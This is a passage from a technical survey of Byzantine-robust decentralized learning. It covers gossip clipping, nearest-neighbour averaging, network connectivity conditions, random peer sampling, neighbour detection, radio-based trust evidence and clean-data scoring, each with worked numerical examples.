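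Suppose a node holds 0 and gives weight 0.2 to itself and to each of four neighbours. Three neighbours are honest and hold 1, 1 and 2, so $\tau_i = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$, and the fourth, which is Byzantine, can move the node by at most 0.49. To compute this threshold, the node has to leave the Byzantine neighbour out of the sum. If the Byzantine neighbour sends 100, and the node mistakes it for honest and the neighbour holding 2 for Byzantine, the threshold rises to just above 100 and the node clips nothing. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that the formula assumes knowledge of who is honest, which the nodes lack. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a threshold that nodes can compute by treating their closest neighbours as the honest ones, but the theorem does not cover it.

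According to Farhadkhani and colleagues, the theorem also holds only when at most one node in 10,240 is Byzantine. In simulations of agreement, ClippedGossip did much better than that limit suggests. Its error was small until the Byzantine weight became large relative to the square of the spectral gap, a measure of how quickly gossip spreads among the honest nodes. The trimmed mean and the median of neighbours' values had large errors even with little Byzantine weight and good connections.

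### Averaging the nearest models

Farhadkhani and colleagues avoid thresholds by using nearest neighbor averaging, in which every node sends its model to every other node. Because a Byzantine node may never send its model, each node waits for only $n-f-1$ models. It drops the $f$ farthest from its own and averages the rest with its own, for a total of $n-2f$ models. A signature-based broadcast prevents a Byzantine node from sending different models to different receivers.

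In the seven-number example with $f = 2$, a node that holds 1.0 waits for four models. The first four to arrive are 0.9, 1.1, 5 and 6. The node drops 5 and 6 and averages the other two with its own model, which gives 1.0. Nearest neighbor mixing uses the same idea on a server to prepare updates for a second rule, whereas here the average is the final result.

If $n \ge 11f$, each mixing step reduces the disagreement to at most 0.988 of its previous value. This bound is weak, since halving the disagreement could take 58 steps, but it is enough for training. With worker momentum, the permanent error is of order $(f/n)G^2$, which is the best possible order. With two Byzantine hospitals, the condition requires at least 22 hospitals, not twelve. A second guarantee holds for $f < n/5$, which covers two Byzantine hospitals out of twelve but requires roughly $1+f$ times as many gradients.

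In tests on two image-classification tasks where one fifth of the nodes were Byzantine, nearest neighbor averaging beat earlier robust methods under four attacks and nearly matched ordinary training without a server. Its main drawback is the amount of communication. Twelve hospitals exchange 132 copies of the model per mixing step, and a thousand nodes would exchange almost a million.

### A condition on the network

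Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx set out to find how many Byzantine neighbours a sparse network can tolerate. Each honest node applies

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, F\big(\theta_i - \theta_j \text{ for each neighbour } j\big),$$

where $F$ is a robust version of the sum. Let $b$ now be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has. $F$ has quality $\rho$ if, for any list of vectors $z_j$ of which at most $b$ are Byzantine,

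$$\Big\|F(z) - \sum_{j\text{ honest}} z_j\Big\|^2 \le \rho\, b \sum_{j\text{ honest}} \|z_j\|^2 .$$

A smaller $\rho$ is better. Dropping the $b$ longest differences gives $\rho = 4$, and on a full network this amounts to nearest neighbor averaging. Shortening every difference to at most the length of the $2b$-th longest gives $\rho = 2$. Setting that length requires only a value for $b$, unlike setting ClippedGossip's threshold.

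The network's effect on gossip depends on its Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per node. Each diagonal entry is the node's number of links, and each off-diagonal entry is $-1$ if the two nodes are linked and 0 if not. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, $\mu_2$, is called the algebraic connectivity and is positive exactly when the network is connected. Every eigenvalue $\mu$ after the first corresponds to a pattern of disagreement that plain gossip multiplies by $1 - \eta\mu$ in each step, so the pattern for $\mu_2$ fades most slowly. For the chain of three nodes, the eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3. For a fully connected network of $h$ nodes, every eigenvalue except the 0 equals $h$.

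Let $\mu_2$ and $\mu_{\max}$ be the second-smallest and largest eigenvalues for the honest nodes and the links among them. Gaucher and colleagues prove that if

$$2\rho b \le \mu_2$$

and $\eta \le 1/\mu_{\max}$, one step lowers the disagreement to at most $\big(1 - \eta(\mu_2 - 2\rho b)\big)V$ and shifts the average by a squared distance of at most $2\rho b\,\eta V$. At equality the theorem no longer promises any reduction.

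The proof compares how much disagreement gossip removes with how much Byzantine nodes can restore. Let $D$ be the sum of the squared differences over all links between honest nodes. Plain gossip lowers the total squared disagreement by at least $\eta D$. The squared errors of $F$ sum to at most $2\rho b D$ over all honest nodes, where the 2 arises because every link has two ends. These errors can restore at most $\eta \cdot 2\rho b D/\mu_2$, which is less than $\eta D$ when $2\rho b < \mu_2$.

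Repeated steps bring the disagreement down to zero, but the shifts in the average add up. With $r = 2\rho b/\mu_2$ and $g = \mu_2/\mu_{\max}$, the total squared shift is at most

$$\frac{4r}{g(1-r)^2}\,V .$$

A single mixing step always leaves the honest models closer, on average, to the honest average they started from. After many steps, they may agree perfectly but be further from that average than they were at the start. In training, one mixing step per gradient step leaves a larger permanent error than several, so an operator can improve accuracy with extra communication.

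### Nine nodes in numbers

Suppose eight honest nodes each have links to all but one of the other honest nodes, and a single Byzantine node has links to all eight. Four honest nodes hold 0 and four hold 1, and each one's missing link is to a node with the other value. The graph of honest nodes has $\mu_2 = 6$ and $\mu_{\max} = 8$. With $b = 1$ and the clipping rule, $2\rho b = 4$, so the condition holds. Let $\eta = 1/8$.

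A node at 0 has three honest neighbours at 0, three at 1, and one Byzantine neighbour. The second-longest difference is 1, so the Byzantine value counts for at most 1. If the Byzantine node pushes the two groups apart, the nodes at 0 move to $(3-1)/8 = 0.25$ and the nodes at 1 move to 0.75. The gap between the groups halves in every round, and the average stays at 0.5.

The Byzantine node can instead push the other nodes upwards. The nodes at 0 then move to $(3+1)/8 = 0.5$ and the nodes at 1 move to $1 - (3-1)/8 = 0.75$. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size in each round, but the average drifts up and the nodes converge to $2/3$. So the Byzantine node can slow the agreement or bias it, but the more it does of one, the less it can do of the other.

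The guarantees are much looser than these results. They ensure only that $V$ falls to 0.75 of its value per step, while in the first case it falls to 0.25. They bound the total shift at 2.8, while the actual shift is 0.17. Dropping the longest difference instead of clipping it gives $2\rho b = 8$, which violates the condition. Dropping still works against a Byzantine node that pushes the groups apart, but more slowly. The Byzantine node can keep its own difference slightly under 1 so that each honest node drops a true difference, and the gap between the groups then shrinks by only about a quarter per round.

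An operator who does not know which nodes are honest cannot directly compute their algebraic connectivity, $\mu_2$. The operator can still find a lower bound, because a standard result in graph theory shows that removing a node lowers algebraic connectivity by at most 1. The full nine-node network has an algebraic connectivity of 7, so the eight honest nodes must have at least 6. To set the step size, the operator can safely use the largest eigenvalue of the whole network, here 9, because it is never smaller than that of the honest part.

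### The breakdown point

Gaucher and colleagues also prove a matching negative result. If $2b \ge \mu_2$, no algorithm is guaranteed to bring the honest nodes closer to their average on every network with those values of $b$ and $\mu_2$.

One of the networks in their proof has six nodes in three pairs. Each node is linked to its partner and to one node in each of the other pairs, and one unknown pair is Byzantine. The four honest nodes form a ring with $\mu_2 = 2$, and each has one Byzantine neighbour, so $2b = \mu_2$. Suppose the first pair holds 0, the second reports 0 and the third reports 1. If the third pair is Byzantine, all honest nodes already hold the honest average, so the algorithm must leave them at 0. If the second pair is Byzantine instead, the first pair receives the same messages, so it must again stay at 0. Now suppose the honest pairs hold 0 and 1, and the Byzantine pair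 sends each honest node the value that node already holds. Neither honest pair moves, so they never agree.

On a fully connected network, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest nodes, $n - f$, and $b = f$. The condition becomes $2\rho f < n - f$, so the Byzantine share $f/n$ must be below $1/(2\rho+1)$. *Adversarially Robust Distributed Optimization* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) presents the condition in this second form.

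| What each node does with the differences | $\rho$ | Condition | Byzantine share on a full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the $b$ longest | 4 | $8b < \mu_2$ | below 1/9 |
| ClippedGossip with its theoretical threshold | 4 | $8b < \mu_2$ | below 1/9 |
| Clip to the $2b$-th longest | 2 | $4b < \mu_2$ | below 1/5 |
| Clip with the best threshold, knowing who is honest | 1 | $2b < \mu_2$ | below 1/3 |
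| Limit for any algorithm | – | $2b < \mu_2$ | below 1/3 |

The last row is the classical limit of one third for networks without a trusted server. It is an open question whether a rule that nodes can run in practice reaches $\rho = 1$. The shares assume that messages arrive on time. If nodes go ahead without waiting for up to $b$ late neighbours, the guaranteed $\rho$ at most doubles.

If all twelve hospitals are linked to each other, they satisfy the condition for clipping, since $4b = 8$ and $\mu_2 = 10$. The sparser network from the previous section, with 45 of the 66 links, does not. If both Byzantine hospitals are among the six central ones, some outer hospital has only three honest links, which limits $\mu_2$ to about 3.3, below the 4 that any algorithm would need. The hospitals could still agree on a number there by dropping extreme values, because the network is 5-robust. The negative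 result concerns the worst network with a given $\mu_2$ and $b$, so other networks with the same values may be easier.

Dropping extreme values keeps each parameter within the range of the honest nodes' values. Iterative methods cannot give the stronger guarantee that the whole model stays among the weighted averages of the honest models unless there are at least $(d+2)f+1$ nodes, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $f$ is the number of Byzantine nodes. With a million parameters and one Byzantine node, this requires over a million nodes. Gaucher and colleagues require only that the average squared distance to the honest average fall, which removes the dependence on $d$.

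Experiments on handwritten digits tested the theory with 26 honest nodes in two fully linked groups of 13. Each node also had eight links to the other group, so $\mu_2 = 16$. The number of Byzantine neighbours per honest node, $b$, ranged from 1 to 11. The theory covers dropping for $b = 1$ and clipping up to $b = 3$, and rules out any guarantee from $b = 8$ onwards. The most damaging attack pushed the two groups apart, exploiting the weak connection between them. It harmed ClippedGossip, dropping and another filtering method more than an older attack that promotes disagreement did, while clipping to the $2b$-th longest difference remained robust. The methods failed in the order that the theory predicts. However, each training experiment ran only once, and the network has the kind of division that this attack exploits.

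### Asking a few random nodes

A fixed network must be dense so that every honest node has enough honest neighbours, wherever the Byzantine nodes are. El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) drop the fixed network in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*. In every round, each node requests the models of $s$ randomly chosen nodes and applies a robust rule to those models and its own. Nodes request models instead of sending them unprompted because Byzantine nodes could otherwise flood everyone with false ones.

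The danger is an unlucky draw. Let $\hat b$ be the largest number of Byzantine nodes that any honest node draws in any round. The robust rule needs $\hat b$ to be less than half of the $s+1$ models. El Mrini and colleagues prove that this holds throughout training with probability at least $p$, for a suitable $\hat b$, if

$$s \ge \left\lceil \max\left\{\frac{1}{(1/2 - f/n)^2},\ \frac{3}{f/n}\right\} \ln\frac{4T(n-f)}{1-p} \right\rceil + 2 .$$

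With 100,000 nodes, a dishonest share of 20 percent, 1,000 rounds and 99 percent confidence, the two terms in the braces are 11.1 and 15. The logarithm is $\ln(3.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 24.2$, so $s = 363 + 2 = 365$, and each node contacts less than 0.4 percent of the others. With 100 nodes, the logarithm falls only to 17.3, and the formula gives 262 peers, more than the 99 available.

For real systems, El Mrini and colleagues therefore replace the formula with a simulation. The number of Byzantine nodes in a random draw follows the hypergeometric distribution. They simulate every draw by every honest node over the whole run, record the largest Byzantine share in any draw, and pick the smallest number of sampled peers $s$ that keeps this share under a chosen limit below one half. By direct calculation from the same distribution, 32 peers are enough for an honest majority with 99 percent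 confidence in the case with 100 nodes. With 40 peers the majority is certain, because only 20 nodes are Byzantine.

In the largest simulation, with 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them Byzantine, and 200 rounds, 30 peers were enough, but by a thin margin. The chance that at least one honest node draws 16 or more Byzantine peers during the run is about 6 or 7 percent.

An honest majority is also not enough for the convergence theorem, which requires the rule's robustness coefficient $\kappa$ to be below $1/6$. Since every rule's coefficient is at least $\hat b/(s+1-2\hat b)$, the worst draw must be less than one eighth Byzantine. The theorem therefore cannot cover a population that is 20 percent Byzantine, however many peers each node asks.

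The experiments went well beyond what the theorem covers. The handwritten-digit test used 100 nodes, ten of them Byzantine, and each node asked 15 peers per round. The worst draw was 44 percent Byzantine, yet accuracy remained very high under three attacks. On CIFAR-10, with 20 nodes, three of them Byzantine, asking six peers gave close to 75 percent accuracy, about as good as asking all 19. Drawing random peers each round also gave higher accuracy than a fixed random network with the same number of exchanges. The difference was clearest when each node had few links, and the worst-off honest node benefited too. This comparison is realistic but puts the fixed-network methods at a disadvantage, because the connections among honest nodes might not have met the conditions those methods require.

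The method requires every node to have a complete list of participants from which to draw uniformly, a direct connection to each of them, and a clock that keeps the rounds in step. The operator also needs a limit on the dishonest share of that list. In an open training run, an attacker can raise this share and be drawn more often by registering more accounts. A Byzantine node can also delay its answer to slow the others down. El Mrini and colleagues exclude this by assuming that honest nodes always respond promptly, so a late answer reveals a fault. They leave open the case of slow honest nodes.

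### Cutting off bad neighbours

In all these methods, nodes keep using messages from Byzantine neighbours and limit the harm, which generally leaves a permanent error. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the Byzantine neighbours. The nodes first train for a while with any suitable robust method, so that their models nearly agree. They then test their neighbours once to identify the Byzantine ones, cut those off and train normally with the rest.

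For the test, each node computes two gradients on separate random halves of a reserved set of examples and sends both to its neighbours. The receiving node estimates the typical gradient with a robust rule and subtracts it from each neighbour's two gradients. The inner product of the two remainders is that neighbour's score. An honest neighbour's remainders are independent noise, so its score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If a neighbour's data is corrupted, both remainders point the same way and the score is large and positive.

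Each node also uses this symmetry to choose its cutoff. Honest scores below $-r$ should be about as common as honest scores above $r$, so the number of scores below $-r$ estimates how many honest neighbours a cutoff at $r$ would wrongly remove. If 20 scores exceed 5 and three lie below $-5$, about 15 percent of the neighbours removed at a cutoff of 5 are probably honest. The node chooses the smallest cutoff that keeps this estimated percentage at or below a target, which was 20 percent in the experiments. The method needs no formula for the distribution of the scores, and such a formula would be unreliable for models with many parameters.

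If the test catches every Byzantine neighbour and the remaining honest nodes are still connected, the squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{(n-f)T}$, as it would with no Byzantine nodes. The unavoidable error of order $(f/n)G^2$ is negligible here because Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest nodes draw their data from the same source, which makes $G$ practically zero. The children's hospital does not fit this assumption, and it would look like a Byzantine node because its data differ from the other hospitals'.

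The experiments used 150 nodes, 20 percent of them Byzantine, on networks where each possible link existed with probability one half. On handwritten digits and a similar set of clothing images, the method caught at least 99 percent of Byzantine neighbours on average under three attacks. On the digits, between 4 and 40 percent of the neighbours it removed were honest, so it sometimes exceeded its target, but enough links remained. Accuracy on the digits was about 97 percent in every case. The robust methods used for the warm-up reached between 11 and 97 percent on their own, and the best of them matched the new method under two of the three attacks. The difference was clearer in the gradients, whose length after 500 rounds was between 0.01 and 0.1 with the new method, and between 1 and 10 or still growing with the others.

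In simulations, detection got worse when the corrupted data closely resembled the honest data, and when 30 percent or more of the nodes were Byzantine. The theorem holds only if each Byzantine neighbour's gradient differs from the honest ones by more than the noise. Since the nodes run the test only once, a participant could behave well until it is over and then send false models to neighbours that no longer use a robust rule.

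## Using outside evidence about which neighbours are honest

Limits such as the ceiling of one half arise because a node cannot tell from messages alone which side is honest. Trust observations can help because they come from a source other than the messages and tend to be higher for honest nodes than for Byzantine ones. A node that collects enough of them can identify its honest neighbours even when most of its neighbours are Byzantine.

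### What a radio signal reveals

Much of this research concerns robots, vehicles and sensors that communicate by radio. A robot can measure how much of a signal's strength arrives from each direction. This profile is nearly the same for all messages from one transmitter, so an attacker that uses a single radio to pose as five robots produces five nearly matching profiles. In 2017, Gil, Kumar and colleagues used this comparison to give each robot a score between 0 and 1. In their analysis and experiments, robots that physically existed scored close to 1 and invented ones scored close to 0.

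A similar check can expose a robot that lies about its position, since its signal arrives from a direction that doesn't match its claim. Robots can also check a neighbour's reports with cameras or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The survey *How Physicality Enables Trust* (2023) reviews evidence of this kind.

A directional profile shows whether a sender is a separate device in the place it claims to be, but not whether its data is right, so a real robot with a broken thermometer would pass the test. The guarantees below therefore cover only misbehaviour that the evidence can detect.

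### Adding up noisy observations

A single observation can easily be wrong. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems*, therefore let each node accumulate them. In round $t$, node $i$ receives a value from neighbour $j$, together with a trust observation $\alpha_{ij}(t)$ between 0 and 1, where 1/2 is neutral. It then does the following:

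1. It adds $\alpha_{ij}(t) - 1/2$ to a running total for that neighbour.
2. It trusts the neighbour in this round if the total is zero or more.
3. During a waiting period of $T_0$ rounds, it only collects observations and keeps its own value unchanged.
4. After that, it averages its value with those of the neighbours it currently trusts, and goes on collecting observations.

If a neighbour's first four observations are 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8, the running totals are 0.2, 0.1, $-0.1$ and 0.2. The node would trust this neighbour in the first two rounds, stop trusting it in the third and trust it again in the fourth.

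The node gives each trusted neighbour a weight of $1/\max(q, m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of neighbours it trusts and $q$ is a setting that limits any one neighbour's influence. It gives the rest of the weight to its own value. Unlike W-MSR, which drops the most extreme neighbouring values, this rule does not take the number of Byzantine nodes as an input.

### Why misjudgments die out

Suppose that observations of honest neighbours average $1/2 + E$ and those of Byzantine neighbours average $1/2 - E$, with $E > 0$. For each neighbour, the node subtracts $1/2$ from every observation and adds up the results. After $k$ observations, the expected total for a Byzantine neighbour is $-kE$, so the node trusts it only if chance raises the total by at least $kE$. Random deviations in the total grow only like $\sqrt{k}$, so this becomes less likely as $k$ grows.

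To make this exact, let $D$ be the sum of the $k$ deviations from their average. For any $s > 0$, the chance that $D$ reaches $kE$ is at most $e^{-skE}$ times the expected value of $e^{sD}$. The observations are independent, so this expected value is a product of $k$ factors, one for each observation. A standard result, Hoeffding's lemma, limits each factor to $e^{s^2/8}$, because every observation lies in an interval of length 1. The chance of misjudging the neighbour is therefore at most

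$$e^{-skE + ks^2/8},$$

which is smallest at $s = 4E$, where it equals $e^{-2kE^2}$. The same bound applies to the chance of rejecting an honest neighbour.

With $E = 0.1$, the bound is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5 percent, after 100 observations and $e^{-10}$, about one in 22,000, after 500. If $E$ is half as large, reaching the same bound takes four times as many observations.

The sum of these bounds over all future rounds is finite, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma each node makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, every honest node trusts exactly its honest neighbours. But no node can tell when the last mistake has happened, because a long run of misleading observations could still come.

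A whole network needs more evidence than a single pair of nodes. With 15 honest nodes and 30 Byzantine ones, there are up to 660 judgments to get right, 210 about honest neighbours and 450 about Byzantine ones. The chance of any mistake from observation $k$ onwards is at most

$$660 \cdot \frac{e^{-2kE^2}}{1 - e^{-2E^2}} .$$

For $E = 0.1$ and $k = 500$, this bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. It falls to 2.8 percent at $k = 700$ and below 0.01 percent at $k = 1{,}000$.

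### Fifteen honest nodes against thirty

Yemini and colleagues simulated networks with 15 honest nodes and up to 30 Byzantine nodes, each linked to every honest node. The evidence was weak, averaging 0.55 for honest neighbours and 0.45 for Byzantine ones, so $E$ was only 0.05. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes always sent the most extreme value allowed, and in the other they stayed close to the honest average and slowly pulled it away. With a waiting period of 150 rounds, the honest nodes agreed on almost exactly the value they would have reached on their own, under both attacks and at every noise level tested.

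The formula does not predict such a good result, since for $E = 0.05$ and $k = 150$ it allows a 47 percent chance of misjudging a neighbour. The bound is loose because it covers any observations between 0 and 1, even ones that jump between the two extremes, while the simulated observations were much less spread out. In the noisiest setting, the total for a Byzantine neighbour after 150 observations averages $-7.5$, with a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the real chance of trusting it is about 0.02 percent. After 25 observations that chance is about 7 percent, so about 33 of the 450 links to Byzantine nodes would pass as honest. Yemini and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for evidence whose variance is known.

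*Resilient Distributed Optimization for Cyberphysical Systems* (Nedich, also spelled Nedić, 2026), a talk by a co-author of the protocol, compared the protocol with W-MSR on a network that again had 15 honest and 30 Byzantine nodes. In results averaged over 500 runs, W-MSR never reached the right value, while the protocol did after a long enough waiting period.

Nedich ran W-MSR with $F = 16$, so each honest node dropped 16 of the 30 false values, averaged in the other 14 and drifted towards the attackers' value. With $F = 30$, each node would drop all the false values, but also every honest value below its own, and the group would drift up to its highest starting value. No choice of $F$ can make up for not knowing which neighbours are honest. The comparison therefore shows how much outside evidence is worth, but is little guide to which of the two methods would do better with the same information.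 The simulated evidence also met every assumption of the theory, and real radio signals may not.

### How far the agreed value can move

Yemini and colleagues prove that the honest nodes reach consensus with probability one, however many Byzantine nodes there are, but Byzantine nodes can still shift the value they agree on. Suppose four honest nodes, all connected to one another, hold 0, and a Byzantine neighbour sends 1. If all four trust it for a single round, they move to 0.2. They stay there after excluding it, because they are then averaging only their own values, which are all 0.2. Setting $q = 20$ would reduce the shift to 0.05, but honest nodes would also take longer to agree.

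The waiting period makes such mistakes rarer. For any chosen $\delta$, Yemini and colleagues give a limit that the shift exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. The limit is proportional to $1/\delta$ and to the largest value a node may send, and it shrinks like $e^{-2T_0E^2}$. For the simulated network with values between $-5$ and 5, $q = 10$, $E = 0.1$ and $\delta = 5$ percent, the limit after 500 rounds of waiting is several hundred, which is useless because no two values can differ by more than 10. After 1,000 rounds it is about 0.03.

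An operator who does not know how long a run will last may find it hard to choose $T_0$. Ballotta and Yemini (2024), in *The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus*, replace the waiting period with a gradual start. Each node computes

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_t\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_t)\cdot(\text{average over trusted nodes, including itself}),$$

where $\lambda_t$ starts below 1 and decays exponentially. Early on, a node therefore stays close to its own starting value and gives its neighbours little influence. In the example with four nodes, $\lambda_0 = 0.9$ would cut the first shift from 0.2 to 0.02. If the nodes judge every neighbour correctly from the beginning, this anchoring does not change the final value, because the starting values have the same weighted average as the values the nodes reach.

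Ballotta and Yemini found that $\lambda_t$ should decay at about the rate at which nodes learn to classify their neighbours, so an operator still needs to know roughly how good the evidence is. If $\lambda_t$ decays too fast, nodes are exposed to early mistakes, and if it decays too slowly, honest nodes take longer to start cooperating.

### From agreeing on a number to minimising a loss

In training, each node also takes gradient steps on its own loss. Applying the consensus protocol directly would give the wrong objective, because nodes with more trusted neighbours can count for more in the result, as node B did in the chain A–B–C. Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, therefore change the weights. Each node tells its neighbours $d_i$, the number of nodes it trusts plus one, and gives a trusted neighbour $j$ the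 weight

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{2\max(d_i, d_j)} .$$

The node keeps the remaining weight, at least one half, for itself. Once all honest nodes classify their neighbours correctly, any two of them give each other the same weight. The weights each node gives out and the weights it receives then both add up to 1, so every honest node's loss counts equally.

In each round, a node averages the models it trusts, takes a gradient step from that average, and moves the result back into a known bounded region if it falls outside. Yemini and colleagues prove that every honest node converges to the exact minimum of the average honest loss, for any number of Byzantine nodes. Differences between the honest nodes' data cause no permanent error, because the nodes use outside evidence rather than the data to identify Byzantine neighbours.

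Convergence is exact because the gradients keep correcting early errors, which plain averaging cannot do. Suppose the average loss is $\mu\theta^2/2$, so the best parameter is 0, and the step size in round $t$ is $2/(\mu(t+2))$. Each step multiplies $\theta$ by $t/(t+2)$. If Byzantine nodes have introduced an error by round 100, it shrinks to about 1 percent of its size by round 1,000.

For this kind of step size, Yemini and colleagues bound the expected squared distance from the optimum after $T$ rounds by

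$$\frac{4h(T-T_0) + C(T_0)}{\mu\,(T-T_0)(T-T_0+1)} .$$

Here $h$ covers the ordinary error of training over a network and grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The term $C$ covers the error from misjudged neighbours. It does not depend on $T$ and shrinks exponentially with the waiting period. The total error falls like $1/T$, and the part due to misjudgments falls like $1/T^2$.

Nedich illustrated this with 15 honest and 30 Byzantine nodes that fitted five parameters by least squares with a small penalty on large values. The honest nodes approached the optimum, while a method built on W-MSR did not. However, the W-MSR method ran with $F = 0$, so it discarded nothing, and the test shows little about how a filter would have done.

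The proof assumes that every honest node's loss is strongly convex and that gradients are exact, but neural network losses are not strongly convex and their training uses noisy gradients. The trust rule does not depend on the loss, so after the last misjudgment the honest nodes would train as if there were no Byzantine nodes. The usual theory would then still suggest that training reaches a point where the gradient is nearly zero. However, early attacks could steer the model towards a worse local minimum, and later gradients might never bring it back.

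### Links that work in one direction

A robot with a strong radio may send results to another whose replies are too weak to reach it, so it gets no direct evidence about whether that robot is honest. In *Fast Distributed Optimization over Directed Graphs under Malicious Attacks using Trust* (Dayı, Akgün and colleagues, 2024), nodes share their opinions of one another. Each node judges the neighbours it receives messages from by its own observations, and judges every other node by averaging the opinions of the neighbours it trusts. This works if at least one honest node receives messages from each Byzantine node, and if every honest node can reach every other through honest nodes.

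Dayı and colleagues also speed up convergence. Each node keeps a running estimate of the whole network's gradient, which allows a fixed step size instead of a shrinking one. The expected error then falls by a constant factor per round, so cutting it to a tenth takes a fixed number of extra rounds, rather than the ten times as many rounds needed at the $1/T$ rate.

Byzantine nodes can also corrupt the running estimate, so each honest node keeps its estimate inside a region that grows over time. The region is small while misjudgments are common and eventually becomes large enough to have no effect. The method also works without a known bounded region for the parameters, but it still needs strongly convex losses.

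### Where the assumptions can fail

These proofs assume that the evidence is right on average. A Byzantine node may send any value it likes, but it cannot control the average of the evidence about it. If an attacker learns to imitate an honest signal well enough to raise that average above 1/2, its neighbours will eventually trust it permanently. Evidence that is weak but still right on average is less dangerous, but it works slowly. Reducing the chance of misjudging one neighbour to $e^{-10}$ takes 500 observations at $E = 0.1$ and 50,000 at $E = 0.01$.

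A node that misbehaves only occasionally can also keep its average score above 1/2. Suppose honest transmissions score 0.8 on average and false ones 0.2. A node that sends false values in one round out of five averages 0.68, so the fixed threshold does not exclude it. Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, instead have each node compare its neighbours' total scores and drop any neighbour whose total is more than $a\,(t+1)^p$ below the highest, where $a$ is positive and $p$ lies between 0.5 and 1.

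The intermittent attacker in this example falls behind by 0.12 per round on average. With $a = 1$ and $p = 0.6$, its expected gap passes the limit after about 200 rounds. With $p = 0.9$, it takes more than a billion rounds. A small $p$ also has a drawback, because honest neighbours' totals drift apart by chance. At $p = 0.6$, the bound on the chance that one honest neighbour leads another by more than the limit is 24 percent after 200 rounds and 4 percent after 10,000.

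The comparison also requires all honest neighbours to have the same average score. If an honest robot averages 0.7 because it is behind a wall, while the others average 0.8, it would fall far enough behind to be excluded after about 300 rounds. The fixed threshold would keep it. An operator therefore has to decide whether intermittent attacks or uneven signal quality is the bigger problem.

**Independence over time.** Random radio noise changes from one message to the next, but a misleading reflection off a wall does not. Yemini and colleagues acknowledge that observations may no longer be independent if the robots and their surroundings stay still. If every observation repeats the first, 500 observations give no more information than one. Their 2022 paper shows that some dependence is harmless, as long as the probabilities of misjudgment still shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.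 Nedich's 2026 talk lists dependent observations as an open problem.

**Links among honest nodes.** The honest nodes must still form a connected network when the Byzantine ones are removed. This is much weaker than $r$-robustness, since one honest path between any two honest nodes is enough. But if the only link between two groups of honest nodes runs through a Byzantine node, excluding it splits the network, and each group settles on its own value. Yemini and colleagues expect that the links need not all be present at once, as long as they connect the honest nodes over any sufficiently long period. Nedich still lists changing networks among the open questions.

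**A known bound on values.** Every node must know the largest value an honest node could send, so it can recognise anything larger as false. Without this limit, a single misjudgment could move the consensus arbitrarily far. If the limit is ten times too high, the guaranteed maximum shift is also ten times larger. The growing regions of Dayı and colleagues do not need a bound on the model parameters.

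Running totals are slow to reflect a change in behaviour. A node that scores 0.6 on average for 1,000 rounds builds up a total of about 100. If an attacker then takes it over and its average score falls to 0.4, its neighbours keep trusting it for about another 1,000 rounds. The method of Aydın and colleagues allows Byzantine nodes to behave well at times, but it requires the set of Byzantine nodes to stay the same. Counting only the last 500 observations would catch the change sooner, but some risk of misjudgment would remain in every round, and the proof that mistakes eventually stop would no longer hold. Nedich describes work on changing sets of Byzantine nodes as far from finished.

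### Applying it to federated learning

Yemini and colleagues name federated learning as one use of distributed optimization, but their theorems do not cover the usual case of training a neural network with noisy gradients. The trust rule carries over easily to a server, which would keep one total per participant and average the updates of those it trusts. Radio evidence is harder to obtain, because a server that receives updates over the internet cannot measure the direction of a phone's signal. The operator of the radio mast would have to supply the observations.

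The waiting period also matters more when training takes only a few hundred rounds. However, participants could generate evidence before training begins by exchanging short test messages instead of model updates, provided that the conditions vary enough for the observations to be independent.

Evidence can also come from sources other than radio. In the earlier example of twelve hospitals, four share labelling software with a bug that puts the group at its breakdown point. An outside radiologist could relabel X-rays drawn at random from each hospital, scoring each one 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they do not. If the radiologist agreed with the sound hospitals on 95 percent of images and with the other four on 60 percent, a threshold of 1/2 would keep all twelve. But Yemini and colleagues note that the method works with any threshold between the two averages, here 0.60 and 0.95.

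With a threshold of 0.8, the evidence favours a sound hospital by 0.15 and counts against a faulty one by 0.2. After 200 images per hospital, the chance of rejecting a particular sound hospital is at most one in 8,000, and the chance of keeping a particular faulty one is at most about one in nine million. The server could then average the updates of the remaining eight hospitals. These bounds would be the same if seven of the twelve hospitals had the bug.

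The children's hospital could stay in the group, since the test doesn't consider how unusual its updates are. But the radiologist must be able to read children's X-rays. A radiologist who mistakes the gaps in growing bones for fractures would often disagree with correct labels, and checking more images would only increase confidence in the wrong verdict.

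## Judging participants by clean data, past behaviour or repeated work

In the hospital example, the radiologist needed access to each hospital's records to check its labels. If the records are private, a server can instead judge the updates using a small set of trustworthy examples of its own, such as a few hundred X-rays labelled by the university. It can also judge participants by their past behaviour, or give several of them the same task and compare their answers.

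### Scoring updates on clean data

Let $\hat L$ be the average loss on the server's clean examples. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server try out each update $g_i$ separately and give it the score

$$s_i = \hat L(\theta) - \hat L(\theta - \gamma g_i) - \rho\,\|g_i\|^2 .$$

The first two terms measure how much the clean loss would fall if the server took a step with this update alone. The last term penalises long updates, which do more damage if they are false. The server drops the $b$ updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest. If $b \ge f$, the method needs only one honest participant. The $k$-th best score overall is at least as high as the $k$-th best honest score, so any false update that survives scores at least as well as an honest one it displaced.

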